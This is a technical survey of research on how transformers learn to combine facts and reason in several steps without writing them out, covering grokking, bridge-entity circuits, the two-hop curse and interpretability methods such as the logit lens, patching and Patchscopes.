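Even when some setting of the weights solves a task, gradient descent, the usual training method, may not find it. Several recent proofs show that it does in simplified cases. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the tree task for a one-layer transformer that writes down every step. To go from goal to root, the model needs one head that attends to the edge ending in the current node. To go from root to goal, it first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it, and a second head signals when to switch direction. The paper proves that training brings the error as close to zero as desired and that the trained model also solves trees of other shapes.

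The proof assumes the following:

- All training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth, and the gradient is an average over all of them.
- The vectors for different nodes are perpendicular and of length one.
- Training starts from zero and changes only the matrices that decide where each head attends. What the heads copy is fixed.

The last assumption matters for the paper's claim that the two heads learn to specialize. The fixed matrices allow one head to write only nodes and the other only the turn signal, so part of the specialization is built in. The model's reasoning is also not emergent, because the training examples contain every step.

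The same is true of a proof for general directed graphs, which can contain cycles and dead ends. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. One attention head proposes unvisited children of the current node, and the other proposes the node to back up to. During training, the signal for unvisited children grows twice as fast as the signal for backing up, on a logarithmic scale, so the model backs up only when no unvisited child is left. The paper includes computer-checkable proofs. In tests on 64,325 search states from 300 random 16-node graphs, the model eventually handled every state correctly.

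Here the first layer is fixed, and training uses a single graph shape with its nodes relabeled in every possible way. If the starting weights are all equal, the head for backing up may never become active. The paper also proves that a transformer with k layers, for k ≥ 3, can check before each move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is nine steps for six layers. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

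Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, study models that answer without written steps. Their theorem covers many tasks, including multi-hop lookups in the prompt. If a model's weights start as combinations of a small set of simple operations, such as "attend to the previous token" or "match what an earlier head retrieved", they remain so throughout training. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers then describe everything that training changes. The proof requires interchangeable tokens, perpendicular vectors and fixed output matrices that write to separate subspaces. The theorem does not show that ordinary models move toward such combinations, though they did in the experiments, or that training ends in a correct solution.

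The theory does help explain which mechanism forms. A three-layer model has three possible pairs of heads for a one-hop lookup, and the starting weights determined which pair learned it, sometimes through a weight that pair didn't use. A memorized association can also slow the learning of the lookup, because it removes the error on every example it answers. If 10% of the queries involve rare tokens and 10% of the rest have an unusual answer, the lookup receives only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the training signal it would otherwise get.

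*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof that comes closest to emergent multi-step reasoning. It shows how the choice of training data affects what a simplified transformer learns when it has to judge whether two nodes are connected. With L layers, the model can handle graphs in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3^L edges. Training mostly on graphs within this limit favors the general algorithm, while graphs beyond it favor a shortcut based on how many neighbors each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when trained only on graphs within the limit. Training on graphs beyond the limit can't fully explain the failures on larger graphs that Saparov and colleagues observed, because their data made shortcuts useless and their six-layer model already had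 more layers than it needed.

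## How a network moves from memorizing answers to combining facts

In the path-finding tasks, the prompt contained every link the model needed. The question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" contains none, so a model must either retrieve both facts from its weights and combine them, or store the answer to the whole question there as a separate fact. Small transformers trained from scratch tend to memorize whole answers first and learn to combine facts only much later, if at all.

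### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found such a delay in networks that learned tables of arithmetic. They gave a two-layer transformer equations of the form a ∘ b = c, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and kept part of the table for testing. In one run, the model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it was close to guessing until about step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly everything right. They named this late improvement *grokking*. When they trained on a larger share of the table, accuracy on the training and test equations rose more or less together.

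Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 makes 7. The finished network turns each number into angles on a circle, adds the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

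where k takes five values and αₖ is a weight for each. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they removed them from the output of earlier checkpoints and measured how much worse the model did on its training examples. This would barely affect a model that had only memorized the answers. The effect grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), although the model was not yet any better at unseen sums. Its accuracy on them jumped only afterward, while *weight decay*, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, was removing the memorized answers. The circle method had therefore formed gradually, before the sudden improvement.

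These networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. Grokking doesn't always require weight decay, however, since the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none.

### The same delay with two-hop facts

Wang and colleagues found grokking in a task that requires knowledge as well as a rule. Their dataset has 40,000 atomic facts about 2,000 artificial entities, with 200 relations. They randomly chose 38,000 of the facts (95%) to appear in training both alone and as parts of two-hop examples. The other 2,000, called *isolated facts*, appear only alone.

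The two-hop rule has a head h, a bridge b, a tail t and two relations, r₁ and r₂. For an atomic fact, the prompt is h, r₁ and the answer is b. For a two-hop example, the prompt is h, r₁, r₂ and the answer is t, so b never appears in the example.

The 38,000 ordinary facts combine into about 722,000 two-hop facts. In the main experiment, training included 273,600 of these, or 7.2 for every ordinary fact. The eight-layer model passed 99% accuracy on its training data at about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen combinations of ordinary facts had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training on the same data, that accuracy came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. On combinations of two isolated facts, the model still failed completely after 2 million steps. It could recall each isolated fact and apply the rule to other facts, but it couldn't apply the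 rule to these, so it lacked *systematic generalization*.

### What forms during the delay

To find the mechanism, the researchers applied the logit lens and activation patching to 300 training examples at checkpoints throughout training. For each patch, they replaced an activation with the corresponding one from the same question with one token changed. They measured how strongly the answer depended on that activation by the share of examples in which the patch changed the answer.

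After grokking, the network does the first lookup in its first five layers and the second in its upper three. In the running example, the prompt would be "Imagine, performer, spouse". The first five layers find John Lennon at the position of "performer" and leave "spouse" unprocessed at the last position. The upper three layers then combine John Lennon with "spouse" at the last position to find Yoko Ono.

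Using the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at the position of r₁ throughout grokking. But the answer depended very weakly on that activation at the start, and much more strongly at the end. The representation of r₂ at the last position also became clearer. They conclude that the second lookup is what forms during grokking, and that the model had previously mapped h, r₁ and r₂ directly to a memorized answer.

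*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would find John Lennon and then not use him. At "performer", the model has no information from later positions, so it can't tell whether another relation will follow. It has to find John Lennon either way, because the one-hop question requires it. In this format, then, a readable bridge entity isn't evidence of two-hop reasoning. In the paper's own model, the bridge entity could be read with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases while the model was still only memorizing.

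A stricter form of patching can test whether the model uses the bridge. Ye and colleagues took the layer-5 vector at r₁ from one question and inserted it into another question with a different entity and different relations. If the vector from "Imagine, performer, spouse" goes into "Jolene, performer, birthplace", the answer should become Liverpool, where John Lennon was born. Neither original question has that answer, so the patch can't succeed by copying a finished answer. The patch almost never worked while the model was memorizing, but it did work, mostly in the middle layers, once the model could answer unseen questions.

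Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, and their results also fit this account. At a very early checkpoint, after 3,000 steps, the final answer was already gaining probability before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which is the wrong order for two-step reasoning. By step 100,000, the order was the same as in the finished model.

The other observation comes from a version of the original experiment in which every entity had a two-token name, like a first and last name. To answer a one-hop question, the model needs only the first name at the position of r₁, because it produces one token at a time. But a linear probe for the last name at that position became more accurate throughout grokking, eventually reaching perfect accuracy. The last name is of little use there unless the model goes on to look up another fact about that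 entity, so finding it is better evidence of a second hop than finding the first name would be.

### Why combining facts wins in the end

Memorizing answers and combining facts both fit the training data, so accuracy on that data doesn't push the model to switch from one to the other. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that grokking occurs when a general solution is slower to learn than memorization but more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then gradually favors the general solution.

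Wang and colleagues estimate efficiency by counting stored facts. A model that memorizes has to store all the atomic facts and all the two-hop facts in the training data:

40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600

A model that combines facts stores the atomic facts in its lower layers, plus a second copy in its upper layers of those that it needs for second hops:

40,000 + at most 40,000 = at most 80,000

Memorizing therefore takes about four times as much storage. This count is crude because it assumes that every fact takes the same amount of storage and ignores the parts of the network that move the bridge entity around, but it leads to several predictions that the researchers could check.

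One concerns the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. The memorizing total is 40,000 + 38,000 × ratio, while the combining total never exceeds 80,000. At a ratio of 18, memorizing requires 724,000 items, about nine times as many, so the model should switch sooner. It did. At that ratio it reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had even finished fitting the training data, which means that there was no grokking delay at all. (Training then covers about 95% of all the possible combinations, so the test is also less demanding.)

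The count also implies that more data shouldn't help if the ratio stays the same, because both totals grow in proportion. When the researchers varied the number of entities at a ratio of 9, the gap in epochs between training and test accuracy hardly changed. Varma and colleagues had expected a critical dataset size above which the general solution is more efficient. The two results are compatible because the rule for modular addition stays the same however many sums the model is trained on, while a model that combines facts has to store every new fact as well as the rule.

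As expected, the switch happened faster with stronger weight decay and slower with weaker weight decay. Pan and colleagues cite later work in which smaller starting weights, like stronger weight decay, favored rule-like solutions over memorized ones.

The ratio may also matter because a higher one gives the network more practice at the second lookup. Every two-hop example uses exactly one fact as its second hop, so at a ratio of 7.2, each ordinary fact appears in that role 7.2 times on average. Ye and colleagues found that the more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the earlier the model could answer unseen questions that used it that way. But raising the ratio also increases how much the network must store if it memorizes the answers, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

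A model can learn ordinary combinations without training on the atomic facts. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on two-hop examples alone, it still learned to answer unseen combinations, though much later. The atomic facts seem to help by giving the model a ready-made representation of each bridge entity.

### Why the second lookup fails for isolated facts

The split at layer 5 explains the failure on isolated facts. The model stores these facts in its lower layers, where it uses them to answer one-hop questions. Nothing in training rewards storing them in the upper layers as well, because they never serve as a second hop. Wang and colleagues checked the failed questions and found that the bridge entity and r₂ were both in place after layer 5, with only the second lookup missing.

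If this is right, an isolated fact should still work as the first hop. Ye and colleagues tested the mixed cases and found three stages of training. The model first memorized, then learned to combine ordinary facts, and later learned to use isolated facts as first hops:

| First hop | Second hop | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Learned in the second stage |
| Isolated | Ordinary | Learned in the third stage |
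| Ordinary | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern over 3.5 million steps, with accuracy over 80% in the second row and close to zero in the last two.

The third stage depends on how consistently the model represents an entity. During memorization, the vector for John Lennon differs depending on whether the model reached him through Imagine or Jealous Guy. In the second stage, the vectors that come from ordinary facts converge, and in the third, those from isolated facts converge with them. A second lookup that works for one of these vectors then works for all of them. The third stage occurred when isolated facts made up 20% of the atomic facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%.

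In larger models and in three-hop tasks, the vectors converged early, but accuracy on unseen questions rose only gradually afterward because the model still had to learn the later lookup.

Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first hops illusory because it depends on representations shaped by ordinary facts. This seems too harsh, since any mechanism that combines facts needs a representation of the middle entity that doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Their claim about the second hop is better supported. When they stopped using certain facts as second hops in the training data but kept them as first hops, the model failed on unseen questions that needed those facts as second hops, and its other answers were unaffected.

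Zhang and colleagues found that the model has already computed the answer to a one-hop question by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to learn to turn it into output. A single linear formula predicts the final vector almost perfectly from the layer-5 vector. Blocking the last position's attention to the previous position in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on one-hop questions but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

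The researchers then tried to supply what was missing by training layers 6 to 8 of the finished model on the isolated facts, using layer-5 vectors for the entity and the relation as input instead of tokens. They alternated this with ordinary training and gave the model no two-hop examples that used isolated facts. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed. This directly supports the explanation, because the change affected only the part of the network identified as the cause of the failures.

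### When both lookups can happen at once

Some questions require two facts but not two lookups in sequence. In another task that Wang and colleagues devised, 1,000 entities each have 20 attributes, such as age, and the model has to classify one entity's value as lower than, equal to or higher than another's. This time, 10% of the atomic facts are isolated. The model again memorized first and generalized much later, but unlike in the earlier task, it also learned to compare entities using their isolated facts.

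Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers do both in parallel, one at each entity's position, and the upper layers compare the values. One copy of each fact is enough, and the isolated facts are already stored in the lower layers, where the lookups happen.

In a harder version, the researchers left the isolated facts about some entities out of training. Training included only some comparisons between these entities and entities with known values. Comparing two entities whose values are both missing requires finding known entities that link them. The model got 99.3% of these questions right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the researchers tested the model on the missing values, it gave most of them correctly, although training had never required it to state them.

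### Whether the architecture is to blame

Wang and colleagues attribute the second-hop failure to the transformer's design, in which layers can't share stored facts. Sharing weights between the upper and lower layers helps, but a standard transformer can also succeed if its training data lead it to store the second copy of those facts.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed the model every atomic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front. The prompt was the placeholder followed by b and r₂, and the answer was t. This put the entity b at the position where the model would hold the bridge during a two-hop question. On a small dataset with 200 entities, 20 relations and a ratio of 12.6, the model learned to combine isolated facts perfectly. Without the extra format, its accuracy stayed near zero.

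The ordinary facts also had to appear in the new format. When only the isolated facts appeared in it, the model didn't learn to combine them, presumably because nothing connected the new format to the two-hop examples. The method also failed without any two-hop examples, so the format doesn't teach the rule by itself. With the original 2,000 entities, the model improved only partly in the same number of steps, and it is unclear whether longer training would produce the full improvement.

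So the standard design doesn't rule out systematic generalization on this task, but generalizing this way probably still takes extra capacity, since the model would have to store every fact it might need twice. The second copy is an inference, because the experiment measured accuracy and didn't locate the facts inside the network.

### Whether the circuit needs grokking

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions the link between grokking and the two-hop circuit. The researchers used the 2,000-entity setup but trained transformers that share weights between layers and can learn to combine isolated facts. One model fitted the usual training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens increasingly found the right bridge entity in questions about isolated facts, but the model answered those questions reliably only after about a million steps.

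A second model was trained on additional two-hop examples that paired each isolated fact with ordinary facts, both as the first hop and as the second. Within 300,000 steps, it too could answer questions about isolated facts, and whenever it answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that both models use the same reasoning path, that this path forms early for ordinary facts, and that grokking only extends it to the remaining facts.

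This contradicts the earlier account less than it appears to, because He and colleagues use "grokking" to mean learning to combine isolated facts, which the standard model never managed, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean learning to combine ordinary facts. A path that exists before a model can combine isolated facts may still have formed while it was learning to combine ordinary ones. The evidence that the two models have an identical path also comes largely from the logit lens, which can detect the bridge entity in a standard model long before the model uses it. A better argument is that the two models did equally well when the researchers later taught them new facts.

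A third model received extra training examples that used isolated facts only as the second hop. Its accuracy rose late, as is typical of grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the bridge entity in its middle layers, though the model might have represented the entity in a form that this method misses. The model also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which suggests that it had learned something narrower than the rule. A late rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to combine facts.

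The circuit can also form without a delay. Wang and colleagues' own model had no such delay at a ratio of 18, so their claim that transformers acquire implicit reasoning only through grokking is too strong. Later experiments do support the existence of the circuit, the order in which its two hops become usable, and the need for practice at the second hop in standard transformers. The delay appears when the training data contain too few combinations, so developers can avoid it if they can supply more.

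He and colleagues also tested how well the skill transfers by adding 2,000 new facts to models that had already learned to combine old ones. The models could often use a new fact at once when it was the first hop. When it was the second hop, they found the bridge entity but not the answer, unless they trained for much longer or received many more examples. This can't be only because the upper layers haven't stored the new fact, since these models use the same weights in both halves. Perhaps the model can at first retrieve the new fact only from the entity's own token, not from the vector it computes for the same entity as a bridge.

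Large language models learn from far less uniform data than these. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that in large-scale pretraining, models shift from memorizing to generalizing at different times in different domains. A model might therefore combine facts in one field while still relying on memorized answers in another, and its overall accuracy would not jump suddenly.

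## Combining facts in large language models

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch know exactly which facts it has seen combined. This is very hard to know for a large language model, because its training text is too big to filter reliably. The model may have read the full answer to one two-hop question but need to combine facts to answer the next. Researchers studying large models therefore use questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in any text, and look for the bridge entity in the model's activations.

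### What current models can answer

The questions in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* join facts that have nothing to do with each other. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. That number is 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard, whom few texts can ever have mentioned alongside rubidium. The model has to answer at once. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. These were the results in January 2026:

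| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. When it couldn't, it did worse than the older Opus 4. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%.

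The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because the model has no setting to turn off its written reasoning. Greenblatt capped responses at 20 tokens and counted any that included reasoning as wrong. He estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on *filler tokens*, here the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt placed after the question. Without them, Gemini's scores were 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's were 17% and 5%. Filler only gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel. Because the text is fixed, it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written reasoning step does. Since filler still helps so much, a shortage of layers can't be the only reason for the failures.

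Dependent steps are still harder than independent ones. In 2023, Leo Gao hypothesized that language models would keep struggling to combine facts, and proposed two questions to test this. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, so the model can look up each number independently. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in 128 of 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model must compute the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

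A rough calculation suggests that depth matters too. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro passes on each intermediate result successfully 60% of the time. A three-hop question has two intermediate results, so the model should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% correctly, close to the actual 34%. For four hops, the expected score would be 22%, well above the actual score. The questions differ between hop counts, so this is only weak evidence that something besides an equal risk of failure at every step limits the model on four-hop questions.

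Newer models seem to have moved that point. In Subramani's informal test, GPT-6 Astra usually answered correctly with four or five dependent steps. The test used variants of a single question, so its results can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's, but they show that failure rates from 2024 are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The older studies are still useful for their findings about how the models work internally.

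### Whether models form the bridge entity and use it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately in LLaMA 2 at three sizes. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with "Thriller" and compared the scores. If the model identifies the singer, the token should score higher with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". This would happen half the time by chance.

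For the second hop, they changed the activation x at that position slightly, in the direction that most increases the score R of Stevie Wonder:

x → x + α∇R(x)

Here ∇R(x) is the direction of steepest increase and α is a very small step. They checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, it should. Chance is again one half, as an untrained network confirmed. At the best layer, the tests succeeded this often:

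| Model size | First hop | Second hop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 64% | 46% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% | 43% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% | 45% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 64% success rate may make the evidence for the second hop seem stronger than it is, because the test counts any movement toward the right output as a success, even a tiny one that leaves the answer the same. The rates in the last column are also close to those expected if the two hops succeeded independently (0.71 × 0.64 = 45% for the smallest model), so they provide no evidence that the model was more likely to use the singer on prompts where it had identified him.

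The results vary widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. In one of these types, the answer is the national anthem of the country that a given president leads.

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggested that this might point to a fundamental limit in the architecture or training. The 2026 results make a strict limit on two-hop questions unlikely.

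More direct evidence comes from an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph shows that the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas, then predicted "Austin" from two features, one for Texas and one for saying a capital. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", and the feature for saying a capital can't single out Austin by itself, so the graph has the structure of a two-hop chain.

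If Texas is a real intermediate step, replacing its representation with California's should change the answer to Sacramento. The researchers tested their graphs with such replacements. For example, with the prompt "the opposite of small is", replacing the representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym" changed the answer from "large" to "little". They report that they could also manipulate the Texas step.

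The Dallas example is a single case, chosen as a simple introduction, so it doesn't provide a success rate. In Anthropic's later experiment, swapping the bridge entity, such as spider for ant, changed the answer as intended in more than half of the questions for every model. Large models therefore form and use bridge entities, though not on every question.

### Why the second hop fails

Biran and colleagues compared two-hop questions that a model answers correctly with ones it gets wrong even though it answers both hops correctly on their own. They tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers, using 172 to 656 correct cases and 202 to 595 failures per model.

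To find the bridge entity, the researchers used *Patchscopes*, a method that uses the model itself to describe a vector. They wrote a prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in "x". They then replaced the vector for "x" with one from the two-hop question and let the model continue the text. If the output is "John Lennon", the vector contained enough information to identify him. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can find names of more than one token, and it works better in early layers.

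When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered John Lennon at the word "Imagine" in 46% of cases, on average first at layer 8.9. It recovered Yoko Ono at the last position in 74% of cases, on average first at layer 13.5. The researchers also blocked the last position from attending to the song title, seven layers at a time. From this and two other methods, they concluded that important information had moved between the two positions in at least 71% of cases for every model, mostly in the middle layers.

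In the failures, the bridge entity appeared in LLaMA 3 8B just as often, but not until layer 11.9 on average. Biran and colleagues infer that the model resolved the first hop too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second. However, the delay exceeded two layers in only two of the six models, and in two others the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

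*Back-patching* is a better test of the idea. The researchers record the vector at one position in a later layer, run the same question again, and insert it at the same position in an earlier layer. With "Imagine", they might move a vector that already represents John Lennon from layer 15 to layer 5. The model can then process the vector with layers that hold more facts, and it has ten extra layers to finish.

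Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. A failure counted as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the repairs may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a method of analysis and consider chain of thought far more effective in practice. The repairs show that the model could have answered many of the failed questions without any new knowledge, but not whether it failed because its upper layers lacked the right facts or because it had too few layers left, since back-patching remedies both.

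*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Patchscopes to correctly answered questions of two to four hops. At the last position in Llama 3, the entities in four-hop questions appeared in reverse order. The three bridge entities first appeared at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average, and the answer at layer 4.2, whereas if the model resolved one hop after another, each entity should appear in a later layer than the one before it.

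For two hops, this needn't contradict the account by Biran and colleagues. The answer appeared before the bridge entity at the last position (layer 10.1 against 11.8), but the bridge entity had been readable at the end of the subject's name since layer 4.6. In their own results for LLaMA 3 8B, the answer also appears before the bridge entity at the last position. This explanation doesn't work for three hops, because the answer appeared at layer 4.6 or earlier, and the second bridge entity wasn't readable at any position until layer 7.4. The averages may come from different questions, since Patchscopes doesn't recover every entity every time. A direct association between the question and the answer could also make the answer readable early. The evidence that large models go through one hop at a time is much better for two hops than for three or four.

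### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided memorized answers by teaching models new facts. They invented 693 chains, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts of every chain, in separate documents and 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

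All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the middle step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the probability that the two open models gave to the right answer, and it was about the same as for answers shuffled between questions. This failure to combine facts from separate documents is called the *two-hop curse*.

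It depends heavily on where the facts come from:

| Source of the two facts | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both new, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both new, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both new, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First new, second known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The model's success when both facts appear in the same document is weak evidence that it chains them. Balesni and colleagues point out that if Russ and Showing occur in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay. In the prompt experiment, the model had to find the right chain among ten others, but it could attend to both facts directly, so it didn't need to retrieve either from its weights.

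In the last row, which is the most informative, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B only that, for instance, the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favorite language. The model already associated Scala with Martin Odersky, but no document connects him with Nadia, so it had to combine the two facts to answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It scored 20% on the combined questions, a little under a third of what it could have achieved with the facts it recalled.

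Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising, but it matches the pattern in small transformers trained from scratch. Those models learned to use an isolated fact as a first hop if they had practiced using the other fact as a second hop. Pretraining text probably contains many sentences that use the creator of Scala as a second hop, but no sentence in the fine-tuning data used the birthplaces of the 243 test spouses that way. If this explanation is right, a model should fail when it learned the first fact in pretraining and the second in fine-tuning. The experiments didn't include that combination.

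The training may also have done little to move the models beyond memorizing. Each pair of single facts came with at most one two-hop fact, compared with 7.2 for every ordinary fact in the main experiment by Wang and colleagues. The open models were trained on the data only once and without weight decay. So the curse shows that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts fails to teach models to combine them, but it doesn't establish that large models can't learn to do so.

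A model can only chain two facts if it stores the first in a lower layer than the second. With facts spread evenly over the layers, this should happen by chance about half the time, so the wrong order alone couldn't explain a complete failure. The researchers still enforced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance.

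The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues suggests why a fact's location isn't enough for a model to combine it with another fact. One-hop training had taught the upper layers of their small model to output facts, but not to look them up from a bridge entity.

A bridge entity's vector also differs from the one the model produces when the entity is named in the input. Zhang and colleagues compared an entity's vector after layer 5, when the model had computed it as a bridge, with its vector after layer 1, when the entity's own token was in the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003. Nothing the model had learned about John Lennon from his name would carry over to such a bridge vector. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the network share their weights, the similarity rose to 0.81 and most of the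 failures disappeared.

Balesni and colleagues had guessed the same cause. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns a representation of Hay that is good for producing the word "Hay", but that representation may be useless for looking up where Hay was born. Writing the name removes the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as an ordinary input token.

The mismatch is probably less severe in large pretrained models. If their early layers couldn't interpret vectors from later ones at all, back-patching would hardly ever work. (A related architecture, back attention, builds such a path from later layers to earlier ones into the model.)

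### Telling a shortcut from a chain

Direct associations are the most common shortcut for factual questions. Biran and colleagues deleted part of the question, which detects a model that links Imagine or "performer" with Yoko Ono but misses one that has memorized the answer to the whole question. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorized answers from the pretraining text explain much, but not all, of the success on real-world two-hop questions. They avoid this problem by using invented people, who can't appear in the pretraining text. Greenblatt uses arbitrary combinations of facts, such as one involving rubidium and the Nobel Prize. These are very unlikely to appear in the pretraining text, though they could, and they test facts that the model learned in the normal way.

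A model may also have both routes at once. According to Balesni and colleagues, the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain genuine two-hop circuits alongside shortcut circuits. Researchers can then determine how much each route contributed to a single answer only by intervening on the model.

Arithmetic has a shortcut of its own. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions such as

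m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22

and asked for b. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so that every number was a single token. When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve them one by one. It got every problem of up to five steps right, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never trained on more than five.

To check that the model computed the intermediate values, the researchers changed the numbers in a problem but kept an intermediate result the same. For example, 4 + 6 + 5 and 4 + 1 + 10 both equal 15. Swapping activations between two such problems had little effect after the second step, but a clear effect if the results differed. So the later activations carried the result rather than the numbers used to compute it. The model also failed completely when it could attend only to the current step, and recovered quickly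 once it could also attend to the previous one.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the order of the steps varied. The model tended to collect all the numbers with their signs and add them up. For the problem above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, this shortcut works however the steps are arranged, but it fails when a variable comes after a minus sign. If the second step is z = 11 − m, the right answer is still 22, because m is 11 and z is 0. The shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23, because it ignores that subtracting m reverses the signs of the numbers that make up m. Therefore, only problems with a subtracted variable can distinguish the two methods.

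Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in the leading language models of the time and concluded that these models also use shortcuts for this kind of arithmetic. Their paper's title overstates their results, because their own model did reason step by step when its training data had a fixed order.

Guessing is the third way to get an answer without a chain, and it matters most when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asked for the birth year of one of the other three. A model that picks one of the three years at random will be right a third of the time, which would look like impressive reasoning if the baseline were guessing among all possible years.

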